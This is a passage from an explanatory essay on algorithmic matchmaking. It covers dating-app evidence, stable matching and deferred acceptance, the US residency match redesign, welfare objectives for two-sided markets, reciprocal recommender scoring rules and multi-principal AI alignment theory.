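Evidence on how much real users hold back is mixed. *Mr. Right or Mr. Best* (Shen, Dang and Zhang, 2024) cites two earlier studies. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan found that users of one dating app understated their interest in others when the app showed how popular those people were. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely found no strategic behaviour on a site where users searched for themselves. Holding back probably depends on what users give up by approaching someone and how visible a rejection is. Many apps now reveal a "like" only if the other person has sent one too, which spares people an open rejection and should make their likes reflect their interest more accurately. A daily cap on likes works against this, because each like sent to someone unlikely to return it leaves one fewer for somebody else. People can also misreport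 their rankings to a central matching procedure, which raises separate problems.

### How much to show before the first message

Shen and colleagues studied how the amount of information on a profile affects matches. They followed 33,504 new users of a large Chinese dating site in 2011 and 2012. The site first showed users a short profile with age, education, home city and usually a photo. Users could message the person right away or open a longer profile with details such as height and income.

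The two sides often wanted incompatible things. Men favoured women about 10 cm shorter than themselves, while women favoured men about 19 cm taller. As the height gap grows from 10 cm to 19 cm, the man becomes more appealing to the woman, but she becomes less appealing to him.

Men who wrote after seeing only the short profile were about five percentage points more likely to get a reply than men who had read the long one. For women the difference was seven to nine points. These are large effects on a site where about 10% of men's approaches and 25% of women's led to a reply. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that details help people pick out their own favourites, who tend to be less interested in them.

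Users chose for themselves when to open a long profile, so the comparison isn't a randomized experiment. The researchers allowed for differences between senders and between recipients, and they found the same effect in online experiments. Their explanation of the effect is less certain. They estimated each man's tastes from the messages he sent, but the recorded attributes explained only about half a percent of the variation in whom men wrote to. They also assumed that users didn't hold back for fear of rejection, because the site displayed no popularity scores, but a man can guess from a photo that a woman gets many messages.

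Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that a matchmaker should hide the details. Withholding facts raises the number of replies partly by postponing refusals. If Maya learns on the third date that a man doesn't want children, she has lost three evenings to a match that the app recorded as a successful conversation. Withholding facts also leaves users less informed, and a reflective preference is by definition an informed one.

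### Reflective preferences and paternalism

The case for serving reflective preferences is that they are closest to the reason people sign up. Maya did not join to look at Leo's photographs. She already tries to resist her impulses, for instance by deleting the app on Sunday night, but a system that learns only from her clicks always serves those impulses. An operator has also seen thousands of people make the same choices, so it may know better than she does how those choices turn out.

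The objection that serving Maya's reflective preference is paternalistic has force here. Nobody can observe that preference in advance, so an operator that says it serves one is acting on its own theory of what is good for her. She is an adult and may choose to pursue Leo knowing that she could have a bad year. The theory is also hard to refute, because if she dislikes a recommendation, the operator can say that she will come to like it, as matchmaking parents have long told their children. OkCupid did find that people give a recommendation more of a chance when the system presents it as a good match.

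As people often reply, the operator can't avoid choosing, because a list ordered by clicks also favours one of Maya's wishes over another. But this shows only that somebody must choose the order, not that the operator may use its own judgement to do so.

A better reply is to let Maya choose, so that the app follows a reflective preference she has stated instead of inferring one for her. When she joins, and every month or so after that, the app can ask whether to go by what she told it or by what she clicks on. A few months after each introduction, it can ask whether she was glad of it. If she wants a day's delay before she can switch back to browsing by looks, she can set that herself.

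This only partly answers the objection. Most people never change a default, so the operator's initial setting will decide for them. Those who answer the later survey will often have found someone, which gives them reason to think well of how it happened. The operator should therefore also survey people who left without finding anyone.

How the system uses its guess also matters, because Maya can still look for Leo if it moves him down the list, but not if it removes him. Similarly, a job site can show the nurse the hospital's vacancy with an estimate of her chances, and let her decide whether applying is worth an evening's work.

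## Stable matching and the advantage of the side that proposes

Even a matchmaker that knew exactly what every user wanted would have to disappoint some of them. Economists usually start by asking whether a matching is stable. It is stable if nobody has a partner they find unacceptable and there is no blocking pair, meaning two participants who both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. Suppose a matchmaker assigns a nurse to a clinic, but she would rather work at a hospital that also prefers her to the nurse it got. She and the hospital can easily make their own agreement, leaving the clinic and the hospital's original nurse to look for new matches.

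The best evidence that stability matters comes from medicine. Several regions of Britain's National Health Service set up schemes to assign new doctors to posts. The schemes that produced stable matchings were still running decades later, but regions mostly abandoned the ones that produced unstable matchings (Roth and Peranson, 1997, *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*). The regions didn't choose their schemes at random, but they were all assigning doctors within the same health service, so the comparison is fairly good.

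A blocking pair only threatens a matching if the two people can find each other. Doctors know which hospitals they interviewed at, but on a dating app, two people who would prefer each other to their current matches may never learn that the other exists, so they don't leave those matches for each other. For an app, stability is therefore more a way to check whether the matchmaker missed pairs who both wanted each other than a way to predict whether matches will break up.

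### Deferred acceptance on a small example

Suppose three applicants (a1, a2 and a3) want jobs with three employers (b1, b2 and b3), each of which has one post.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| a2 | b2 | b3 | b1 |
| a3 | b3 | b1 | b2 |
| b1 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| b2 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| b3 | a1 | a2 | a3 |

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), first published in 1962, contains the same pattern of rankings, with men and women in place of applicants and employers.

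In deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally holds the best acceptable application it has received and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then apply to the next employer on their lists, and an employer that gets a better application drops the one it was holding. This continues until nobody has a new application to make, and the employers commit only then.

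Here it takes one round. a1 applies to b1, a2 to b2 and a3 to b3, so each employer gets a single application and holds it. Every applicant gets their first choice, and every employer gets its last choice. The matching is still stable, because no applicant wants to move.

If the employers propose instead, b1 makes an offer to a2, b2 to a3 and b3 to a1. Each applicant holds the only offer they get, so every employer gets its first choice and every applicant gets their last.

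There is also a compromise, which neither version of the procedure finds:

| Stable matching | Applicants get | Employers get |
|---|---|---|
| a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3 | first choices | third choices |
| a1–b2, a2–b3, a3–b1 | second choices | second choices |
| a1–b3, a2–b1, a3–b2 | third choices | first choices |

In the compromise, a1 would rather have b1, but b1 prefers its current match, a3. The same is true of a2 and b2, and of a3 and b3. The other three possible matchings are all unstable. In each, one applicant gets their last choice, although they and their second-choice employer would prefer each other to their current matches.

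### Why the proposing side does best

Deferred acceptance always ends in a stable matching. If an applicant prefers another employer to their match, that employer must already have rejected their application for someone it preferred. Employers only replace an applicant with one they like better, so that employer still prefers its final match to the applicant it rejected.

The proposing side also gets its best stable outcome. An employer is "possible" for an applicant if some stable matching pairs them. Gale and Shapley proved that an employer that is possible for an applicant never rejects them during the procedure. Suppose no such rejection has happened yet, and b1 now rejects Ann because it prefers Bob. Bob has applied to b1, so every employer he likes better has already rejected him, and none of them is possible for him. If a stable matching paired Ann with b1, Bob would have to end up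 somewhere he likes less than b1, so he and b1 would form a blocking pair. This contradicts stability, so b1 was not possible for Ann.

The other side gets its worst stable outcome. Suppose applicants propose and employer b1 ends up with Ann. If another stable matching gave b1 somebody it liked less, Ann would be somewhere else. But b1 is the best employer she can get in any stable matching, so she would prefer b1, and the two would form a blocking pair.

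More generally, the stable matchings form a lattice, meaning that any two can be combined into one that is better for a given side and one that is worse. If every applicant keeps whichever employer they prefer from two stable matchings, no two applicants pick the same employer, the result is also stable, and each employer gets the applicant it likes less of its two. In the small example, the lattice is a straight line with the compromise in the middle. So if one stable matching is better than another for every applicant whose partner changes, it is worse for every employer whose partner changes.

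The same people are also left unmatched in every stable matching. Economists call this the rural hospitals theorem, after rural hospitals that struggled to fill their posts. When applicants propose, they get their best outcome in any stable matching, so anyone who has a job in some stable matching also has one in this one. Employers get their worst, so any employer that fills its post here fills it in every stable matching. Because the number of hired applicants always equals the number of filled posts, the same applicants and employers must find partners every time. Roth extended the result in 1986 to employers with several posts. A hospital that fills only some of its posts gets the same people in every stable matching, so changing who proposes won't help it fill the rest.

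All of this depends on having two separate sides. On a service like Grindr, where any user can pair with any other, a stable matching may not exist. Gale and Shapley showed this with four boys looking for roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, the third's is the first, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever shares with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two is always willing to take him in.

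### Why no stable procedure makes honesty safe for everyone

When applicants propose and each wants one job, the procedure is strategy-proof for applicants, meaning that none of them can gain by submitting a false ranking. Employers sometimes can. In 1982 Roth proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for both sides.

Ana and Ben's case shows that any stable procedure can give someone a reason to lie. Both ways of filling the two posts are stable, so the procedure has to choose one. If it chooses the one the nurses prefer, with Ana at the hospital and Ben at the clinic, the hospital can get Ben by claiming that Ana is unacceptable. The only stable matching for the new lists puts Ben at the hospital, so every stable procedure must produce it. If the procedure instead chooses the matching the employers prefer, Ana can get the hospital by claiming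 that she would never work at the clinic.

If the applicants propose as before in the three-by-three example, a single employer, b1, can overturn the entire result by falsely listing a2 as the only acceptable applicant.

| Round | New applications | What the employers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 to b1, a2 to b2, a3 to b3 | b1 rejects a1 |
| 2 | a1 to b2 | b2 takes a1 and drops a2 |
| 3 | a2 to b3 | b3 takes a2 and drops a3 |
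| 4 | a3 to b1 | b1 rejects a3 |
| 5 | a3 to b2 | b2 takes a3 and drops a1 |
| 6 | a1 to b3 | b3 takes a1 and drops a2 |
| 7 | a2 to b1 | b1 takes a2 |

All three employers now have their first choice, although only one of them misreported its preferences. Misreporting this way requires information that real employers seldom have. If a2 had been unwilling to work for b1, b1 would have ended up with nobody.

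### How the US residency match changed sides

People in the United States have quarrelled publicly over whether hospitals or students should propose. New doctors there train in hospital posts called residencies, and most get them through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants interview at hospitals, both sides submit rankings, and a computer assigns the posts. Before the programme began in the early 1950s, hospitals competed for the best students by hiring earlier and earlier. By the 1940s they were typically signing contracts two years before the job started, according to Roth and Peranson in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*.

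In the original algorithm, hospitals did most of the proposing. In 1975 David Gale wrote to ask whether it was the best one for students, and Elliott Peranson, the programme's mathematical consultant, conceded that it favoured the hospitals. Their correspondence remained private until it appeared as an appendix to Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007).

Kevin Jon Williams, a medical student, found the same thing without seeing the letters. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a blog post that sides firmly with the critics, describes how he worked through an example with eight students and four hospitals in the programme's own directory. Many of the students would have done better if students had proposed. Williams and fellow students published their concerns in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. According to the blog, the programme responded by removing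 the example and the detailed description of the algorithm from its materials for students.

Williams also pointed out that students could gain by listing fewer hospitals, although the programme advised them to rank honestly. In a two-by-two case like Ana and Ben's, a student who does this alone gets the hospital she wanted, because the hospital she turns down makes its next offer to the other student, who prefers it, and this frees her first choice. The Sheriff of Sodium is mistaken in warning that she would end up with no post, but is right that shortening a list is risky in general, since a student who cuts hers one hospital too short goes unmatched.

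The dispute intensified in June 1995, when *Academic Medicine* published a longer article by Williams and a defence of the algorithm, *The NRMP matching algorithm revisited* (Peranson and Randlett, 1995). The American Medical Student Association and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen then campaigned for a change. That autumn the programme's board commissioned Roth and Peranson to design an applicant-proposing algorithm and compare it with the existing one.

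Simply swapping the two sides wouldn't have worked, because the real match was more complicated than the textbook version. About 4% of applicants took part as couples who wanted jobs near each other, and 8–12% needed a separate first-year post to go with a second-year one. The proof that deferred acceptance produces a stable matching can fail when couples take part. Suppose a hospital rejects one doctor to hold a place for a married applicant. If the applicant's husband then loses his post in the same city, the couple withdraws, and the hospital now wants the doctor it rejected. With couples in the market, there may be no stable matching at all.

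The new algorithm therefore adds applicants one at a time and repairs any blocking pairs before adding the next. Roth and Peranson tried various orders and chose to add couples after single applicants because that produced the fewest endless loops. The order barely affected the result, and the algorithm found a stable matching every time they ran it on past data.

They then reran five years of real matches and counted who would have ended up somewhere else. Roth and Peranson give these figures:

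| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a different match | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| of whom better off when applicants propose | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Hospital programmes with a different match | 20 | 15 | 23 | 15 | 19 |

The change would have affected fewer than one in a thousand of the 20,000 to 25,000 applicants who submitted rankings each year, and about 0.5% of programmes. Over the five years, 65 applicants would have gained and 26 would have lost. In the textbook model no applicant would lose, but here one doctor's better post could come with a first-year job that another applicant would otherwise have got.

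A critic might distrust these numbers because Peranson had defended the old algorithm in print. But the San Francisco Match, which places eye doctors, did its own check after the 1995 article and also found few students at a disadvantage, according to The Sheriff of Sodium, though it still switched algorithms.

The NRMP's board voted unanimously in May 1997 to let applicants propose, and the first match with the new algorithm took place in March 1998. An argument about how much the few affected people stood to gain or lose helped persuade the board. A hospital may hardly notice the difference between its seventh and seventeenth choices, whereas a young doctor may care a great deal whether she spends the next few years in Seattle or Miami. The argument is a good one, but the theory of stability does not support it, because the theory uses only the order of people's preferences and not their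 strength.

### Why the choice of proposer affected so few people

One explanation is that the hospitals largely agreed on which students were best, and the students on which hospitals were best. If every hospital ranks the students in the same order and every student ranks the hospitals in the same order, only one matching is stable.

Roth and Peranson found that the number of interviews also affects how much it matters who proposes, even when tastes are unrelated. They simulated markets in which everyone's ranking was random. When every applicant could rank every post, the share of applicants whose match depended on who proposed rose with the size of the market and passed 90% at 1,000 applicants. When applicants could rank only 15 posts, a roughly realistic number, the share fell below 0.1% in markets with more than 10,000 applicants. In a small specialty with about 100 posts and lists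 of ten, it was about 2%.

The seven-round table shows why short lists have this effect. When b1 rejected a1, it started a chain of rejections that eventually brought b1 a better match. In a large market with short lists, such a chain nearly always ends at a vacant post or an applicant with no choices left before it gets back to whoever started it. This leaves few alternative matchings for the two sides to disagree about.

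The effect is just as small in these simulations, where applicants always report their true preferences. This answers the objection that students in the real match may have already shortened their lists to get better results under the old algorithm, so that their submitted rankings hid how much it disadvantaged them. Roth and Peranson also searched the real data for applicants who could have gained by shortening their lists, and found at most 22 in any year under the old algorithm and nine under the new one.

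An AI matchmaker may lack this protection. Doctors' lists are short because interviews take time, but software can estimate a ranking of everyone on the other side in seconds. FirstDate, which derives its rankings from a questionnaire, could in principle give every participant a complete list. The choice of who proposes might then affect many more people than it does in medicine, especially if tastes vary widely and the two sides are about the same size.

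### When one side is larger

Having one more participant on one side can matter more than who proposes. Suppose a fourth applicant, a4, joins the small example. Their first choice is b1, which ranks them second, behind a2, while the other two employers rank them last. The matching that gave applicants their first choices is no longer stable, because b1 would rather hire a4, who has no job, than keep a1. The compromise matching fails too, because b1 also prefers a4 to a3. Even if the applicants propose, the only stable matching left gives all three employers their first choice and leaves a4 without a job.

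Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2016) showed in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* that this happens in large markets too. They simulated markets with 1,000 men and about as many women, all with random tastes, and recorded how far down his list the average man's partner was.

| Number of women | Average rank if men propose | Average rank if women propose |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 136 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137 |
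| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

With equal numbers of men and women, a man gets roughly his seventh choice if men propose and his 137th if women do. One extra woman removes nearly all of that difference. Men then do well whichever side proposes, whereas they do badly either way if there is one woman too few. If the short side has *n* people and the long side has one more, the average rank of a person's match is about log *n* on the short side and *n*/log *n* on the long side, using natural logarithms. For *n* = 1,000, those are the 7th and 145th choices.

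The rural hospitals theorem helps to explain why. It implies that, with 1,001 women, the same woman is left over in every stable matching. A matching is stable only if every man prefers his partner to her, which is more likely when the men have partners they rank highly. An extra person on the long side has very little bargaining power because they are "essentially unneeded" (Cai and Thomas, 2019, *The Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets*).

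The short side's advantage is much weaker under realistic conditions. Ashlagi and colleagues found that it shrinks as people's tastes become more alike. In *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020) found that the short side gains a large advantage only if people rank more than about (log *n*)² partners, which is 48 when *n* is 1,000 and 117 when it is 50,000. Most real lists are far shorter, and below that length both sides do about equally well.

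Kanoria and colleagues also studied high-school admissions in a large American city, where nearly 75,000 applicants competed for 73,000 places. They removed or duplicated up to 20,000 students at random and reran the match. Around the actual number of applicants, a 1% increase in students lowered the share getting their first choice by about 1%, with no sudden jump. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to most existing clearing houses, though it may be a better guide to matchmakers that rank everybody. On a job site with many more applicants than vacancies, letting applicants propose may help them less than it appears to.

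### Dating without a central assignment

Most dating apps don't assign matches, so their users may not end up in anything like a stable matching. In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) tested this by following the activity of 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego for three and a half months in 2003. They estimated users' preferences from which profiles each user viewed and which of those people the user wrote to. Then they ran deferred acceptance on these preferences and compared the simulated couples with pairs who had exchanged contact details or arranged to meet.

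The two sets of couples were quite similar. The correlation between partners' ages was 0.70 in both, and for education it was 0.12 in the real pairs and 0.15 in the simulated ones. The correlations differed more for looks (0.31 against 0.16). Whether men or women proposed made almost no difference to these correlations. The researchers also found that users would not, on average, have preferred the partners the algorithm chose for them, and concluded that the site was already about as efficient as a central matchmaker.

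That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If people in a stable matching swapped partners with others of the same age, looks and education, the correlations would stay the same, but the new matching could be full of blocking pairs. The comparison of individual partners is weak for a different reason: Hitsch and colleagues could not observe one user's personal taste for another beyond what the profiles recorded, so they had to simulate it at random. In the speed-dating study by Joel and colleagues, this personal taste was the largest part of attraction.

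A newer experiment also suggests that an app's design affects who pairs up. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied a dating platform where users normally had to pay some cost to find out whether a person was interested in them. Users who got this information free ended up with partners less like themselves. A related paper, *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, estimates that such obstacles make the platform's matches significantly less efficient. The site in Boston and San Diego charged people to write first but not to reply, which may be one reason it looked closer to the ideal.

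### What a stable matching can still get wrong

Stability is a useful minimum standard for an operator. If two users would both rather have each other than the partners the operator gave them, and the operator could have known this, it has failed them both. It can't excuse the failure by citing the other side's wishes, because the users on both sides wanted the change.

Stability does not settle which side the matchmaker should favour. In the three-by-three example, the stable matchings include both the best possible result for the applicants and the worst. Gale and Shapley chose the one students prefer because they thought "the colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around", though they admitted that the principle behind this was vague. That reasoning may be right for colleges, but it doesn't apply to a dating app, where neither men nor women exist for the other's sake.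 The app needs another way to choose among stable matchings, such as picking the one with the greatest total benefit or tossing a coin publicly to decide which side proposes.

Stability can also rule out an arrangement that most people would think better. Suppose two nurses, Cara and Dev, both prefer the hospital to the clinic. On a 100-point scale, Cara values the hospital at 51 and the clinic at 50, while Dev values them at 100 and 10. The hospital slightly prefers Cara, and the clinic has no preference. In the only stable matching, Cara goes to the hospital and Dev to the clinic. If they swapped, Cara would lose one point and Dev would gain ninety, but Cara and the hospital would form a blocking pair. An operator that wants the swap has to persuade Cara, compensate her or prevent her from contacting the hospital directly.

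None of these choices helps the people who are worst off, those left without a partner. In a simple market, anyone unmatched in one stable matching is unmatched in all of them, so who proposes affects only people who would be matched either way. In 1996, 7.5% of final-year students at US medical schools went unmatched, and the new algorithm would have placed one more applicant in the entire match.

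The stability test also covers only the people on the preference lists. A hospital that never interviewed a nurse can't rank her, and the matching counts as stable even if the two would have suited each other well. On a job site, the matchmaker decides which nurses the hospital sees, so it could hide half of them and still produce a stable matching among the rest.

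## Combining the two sides' interests into one objective

The three-by-three example in the previous section has three stable matchings, so an operator needs something besides stability to choose among them. The usual tool is an objective, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Any such formula determines how much one user's gain counts against another's loss.

### Five objectives and what they select

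A person's utility, u, is a number that measures how good their match is for them, with zero meaning no match. Suppose all six participants in the example get a utility of 10 from their first choice, 4 from their second and 1 from their third.

| Objective | Formula | Applicants' favourite | Compromise | Employers' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | number of pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
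| Sum of utilities | u₁ + u₂ + … + u₆ | 33 | 24 | 33 |
| Utility of the worst-off | lowest of u₁, …, u₆ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal treatment of the sides | gap between the two sides' totals (smaller is better) | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Nash welfare | u₁ × u₂ × … × u₆ | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 |

All three matchings have the same number of matches, because everybody has a partner in each. The sum is highest at either extreme, where three people get 10 and three get 1. The other objectives all select the compromise. Jain and Vaish (2023), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences*, call Nash welfare a "sweet spot" between adding up utilities and looking only at the worst-off person. They use the geometric mean instead of the product, which ranks matchings the same way.

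Now suppose a second choice is worth 6 instead of 4. The sum for the compromise rises to 36, which is more than 33, so maximizing the sum now also leads to the compromise. Nobody's ranking has changed, so an operator that has only rankings can't know which matching has the higher sum.

Maximizing the sum selects the compromise once a second choice is worth more than 5.5, the average of 10 and 1, which is what each person could expect from a fair coin toss between the two extremes. If a second choice is worth only 4, all six people would prefer the coin toss to the compromise, provided the numbers reflect how they feel about risk. Nash welfare selects the compromise if the operator scores final results, but the coin toss if the operator scores expected values (5.5 to the sixth power is about 27,700). Scoring expected values makes sense when everyone agrees to the procedure in advance, as in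 the residency match, but it is harder to defend to a dating-app user who never heard about the toss.

A simpler flaw of equal treatment is that both sides can do equally badly. For example, the gap between them is zero if nobody gets a match. *Fair Stable Matching Meets Correlated Preferences* (2022) therefore minimizes the gap only among stable matchings, and measures it by how highly people rank their partners.

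### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding utilities makes sense only if a point for an applicant is worth as much as a point for an employer. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The employers could have reported the same preferences on a scale ten times as long, as 100, 40 and 10.

| Objective | Applicants' favourite | Compromise | Employers' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
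| Sum of utilities | 60 | 132 | 303 |
| Utility of the worst-off | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Gap between the sides | 0 | 108 | 297 |
| Nash welfare | 1,000,000 | 4,096,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sum now selects the employers' favourite, while the worst-off rule and the equal-treatment rule select the applicants' favourite. Only Nash welfare still selects the compromise, because lengthening the scale multiplies every matching's score by the same factor.

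Nash welfare avoids the problem of scale but depends on where zero is set. If everyone's utilities were 10 points higher, at 20, 14 and 11, the extremes would score about 10.6 million and the compromise 7.5 million. Having no match is a natural zero, but then a single unmatched person reduces the product to zero. On a dating app with more men than women, every matching would score zero. A common fix is to match as many people as possible first and then multiply the utilities of those who have a partner.

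Ignoring differences of scale also has a moral drawback. An operator that uses Nash welfare can't take into account that a residency may matter more to a young doctor than to the hospital. Counting matches avoids comparisons altogether, but it treats a barely tolerable job like a perfect one.

Rankings and clicks don't supply a common scale for comparing how strongly different users care. A model can infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a user clicks, but carelessness also makes clicks inconsistent. If one nurse picks the hospital over the clinic 95 times in 100 and another picks it 60 times, the second may care less about the difference, or may just be paying less attention.

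Pooling many people's choices can also hide how much each person cares, a problem that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* for chatbots trained on people's comparisons of answers. If 60 people in 100 pick one answer over another, the data can look the same whether the 60 care more or the 40 do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as the best possible average utility divided by the average that the trained system achieves. The loss can be large even with the best training method, and the worst case gets worse the more reliably people pick what they like better, because a choice that is always the same doesn't show how strong the preference is. Halpern and colleagues point out that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help a great deal, and that the time people take to decide also carries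 information.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) put everyone on the same scale in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1, as if everyone had the same number of points to spread over the options. This penalises easygoing people. Someone who would be equally happy with any of ten partners has a utility of 0.1 for each, while someone who wants only one of them has a utility of 1 for that person, so maximising the sum gives the fussy person their choice. Better data won't settle whether that is fair, because it is a moral question.

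### Which of these matchings a computer can find

When each employer has one post, a computer can quickly find the matching with the highest Nash welfare. Jain and Vaish weight each possible pair by the logarithm of the product of the pair's utilities, then look for the matching with the largest total weight. This method ignores stability, so the result may contain blocking pairs.

If each employer can hire two workers, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. An employer's utility is then a sum over two workers, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a separate weight for each pair. Jain and Vaish prove that the problem is NP-hard even when every value is 0, 1 or 2 and nobody places a positive value on more than three others.

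The stable matching that is fairest to the two sides is hard to compute. If nobody's ranking contains ties, fast methods can find the stable matching with the smallest total of ranks, or the one in which the worst-off person gets the best rank, according to *Modeling Stable Matching Problems with Answer Set Programming* (2013). Finding the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' rank totals is NP-hard, even if nobody lists more than three partners. *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019) adds that minimising the rank total of whichever side does worse is hard too. These hardness results concern the worst cases. Where few people have more than one possible stable partner, as in the residency match, an operator may be able to list the stable matchings and compare them.

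### How existing systems score a pair

Many matchmakers never compute a whole matching. They score each pair separately and sort the list. For the nurse, whose estimates were 0.9 and 0.02 for the hospital and 0.5 and 0.4 for the clinic, the common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Formula for predictions a and b | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's interest alone | a | 0.90 | 0.50 |
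| Arithmetic mean | (a + b) / 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Product | a × b | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic mean | 2ab / (a + b) | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The arithmetic mean still ranks the hospital first because the nurse's enthusiasm offsets the hospital's lack of it, which makes the mean a poor rule when either side can refuse the match.

Engineers at the Japanese job site Wantedly, where companies approach job seekers, have for example worked with the product of the two chances. Goda, Hayashi and Saito (2024), in *A Best-of-Both Approach to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations*, show that ranking by the true product would give the most matches, ignoring that popular people can't answer everybody. A site that multiplies the two chances is therefore pursuing the first of the five objectives, the number of matches.

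The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, as *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020) explains. RECON, a dating recommender from 2010, used it, and so does *NBQ* (2026), a recent method for matching users. The harmonic mean can rank pairs differently from the product. A pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher product than a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 (0.27 against 0.25) but a lower harmonic mean (0.45 against 0.50). Choosing the second pair means accepting a slightly lower chance of a match in return for a more even one. In a test described in *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), RECON did better than a version that ignored the other person's interest, at every list length up to 100.

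A formula that treats the two sides alike can still depend mostly on one side's predictions. Suppose employers' predicted interest ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, while applicants' ranges only from 0.3 to 0.6. If the formula multiplies the two, the ranking will mostly follow the employers' predictions, including their errors. Goda and colleagues found that the prediction for whichever side acts first dominated in this way. To correct this, they train another model on a blend of the product and the actual matches.

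*Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) describes work at the Japanese dating app Tapple to replace such formulas with an economic model that also accounts for how many people each user can deal with. In the model, one partner can compensate the other, for instance with gifts, so a pair's score depends on the sum of their interest. Compensation is more realistic in hiring, where it takes the form of wages, than on first dates, because a gift will rarely change the mind of a user who isn't interested in someone.

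### A field experiment on whose preferences to use

*Your Preference or Mine?* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) compares three of these approaches in a randomised experiment on an American dating site with more than a million users. The site gave 5,559 men and 5,196 women a list of 100 recommended people, which it refreshed daily. One group saw people similar to those they had visited or written to, under the title "People you might prefer". Another saw people similar to those who had visited or written to them, under "People who might prefer you". A third saw people similar to those with whom they had exchanged visits and messages, under a title that mentioned both sides' preferences. The control group saw popular users in random order.

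All three groups wrote to more of the recommended people than the control group did, by similar amounts. The larger differences came afterwards. The table shows each group's lead over the control group after a week, on a logarithmic scale and with the number of messages sent held constant. A match means a conversation that went back and forth three times.

| List based on | Replies, men | Replies, women | Matches, men | Matches, women |
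|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own preferences | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Candidates' preferences | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Shi and Zhang write that all three lists led to more matches, but the gain from the list based on the user's own preferences was too small to rule out chance. The other two lists both did significantly better than that one and about as well as each other. The effects are small, perhaps one or two extra matches per hundred users in the week.

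Users who saw a list based on their own preferences also tended to write to the most popular people on it, while the other two groups wrote to less popular people. The groups behaved alike when using the site's ordinary search, which remained open to everyone, so the recommendations hadn't lowered anyone's general standards. Users who had previously looked at a narrow range of people responded more to lists based on their own preferences.

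Shi and Zhang's experiment supports using the other side's interest to get more replies, but it doesn't show that users were better off. The researchers changed the lists and their titles together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. OkCupid's false match scores had already shown that a label alone can keep people talking. The comparison of matches also holds the number of messages fixed, although the lists affected that number. And a week of conversations is weak evidence about welfare, particularly for the people who received the messages, whose experience the researchers didn't measure.

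### Research on AI with several principals

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have studied a similar problem, in which one system acts for several people who disagree. Many start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates for AI agents. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. If the people have the same beliefs, every efficient policy maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

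The theorem implies that an operator with an efficient policy is weighting its users, even if it has never written the weights down, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. The policies it covers include coin tosses. When second choices are worth 4, everyone would prefer the toss to the compromise, so no set of weights selects the compromise.

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail when the principals disagree about facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. An efficient agent therefore shifts weight over time towards the principal whose predictions come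 true.

This result applies better to single contracts than to matchmakers. A nurse who is sure she will stay for years and a hospital that doubts it might both like a lower starting wage with a large bonus after three years. But the theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and choose the agent's policy together beforehand. Users of a dating app do neither. And someone shouldn't be ranked lower on other people's lists because she was too hopeful about her first three dates.

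The work on honesty is more useful. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), studies an AI that watches several people act, infers what each wants and maximises the sum of their utilities. Each person can gain by exaggerating, and Nash welfare has the same weakness. In the three-by-three example, if a1 claims that their second and third choices are each worth only 0.5, the applicants' favourite wins with 1,000, against 512 for the compromise and 500 for the employers' favourite, and a1 gets their first choice.

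A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that incentives to misreport preferences are nearly unavoidable when people can have any preferences over the outcomes. Matching partly avoids this because participants care only about their own partners, which is why deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof for one side.

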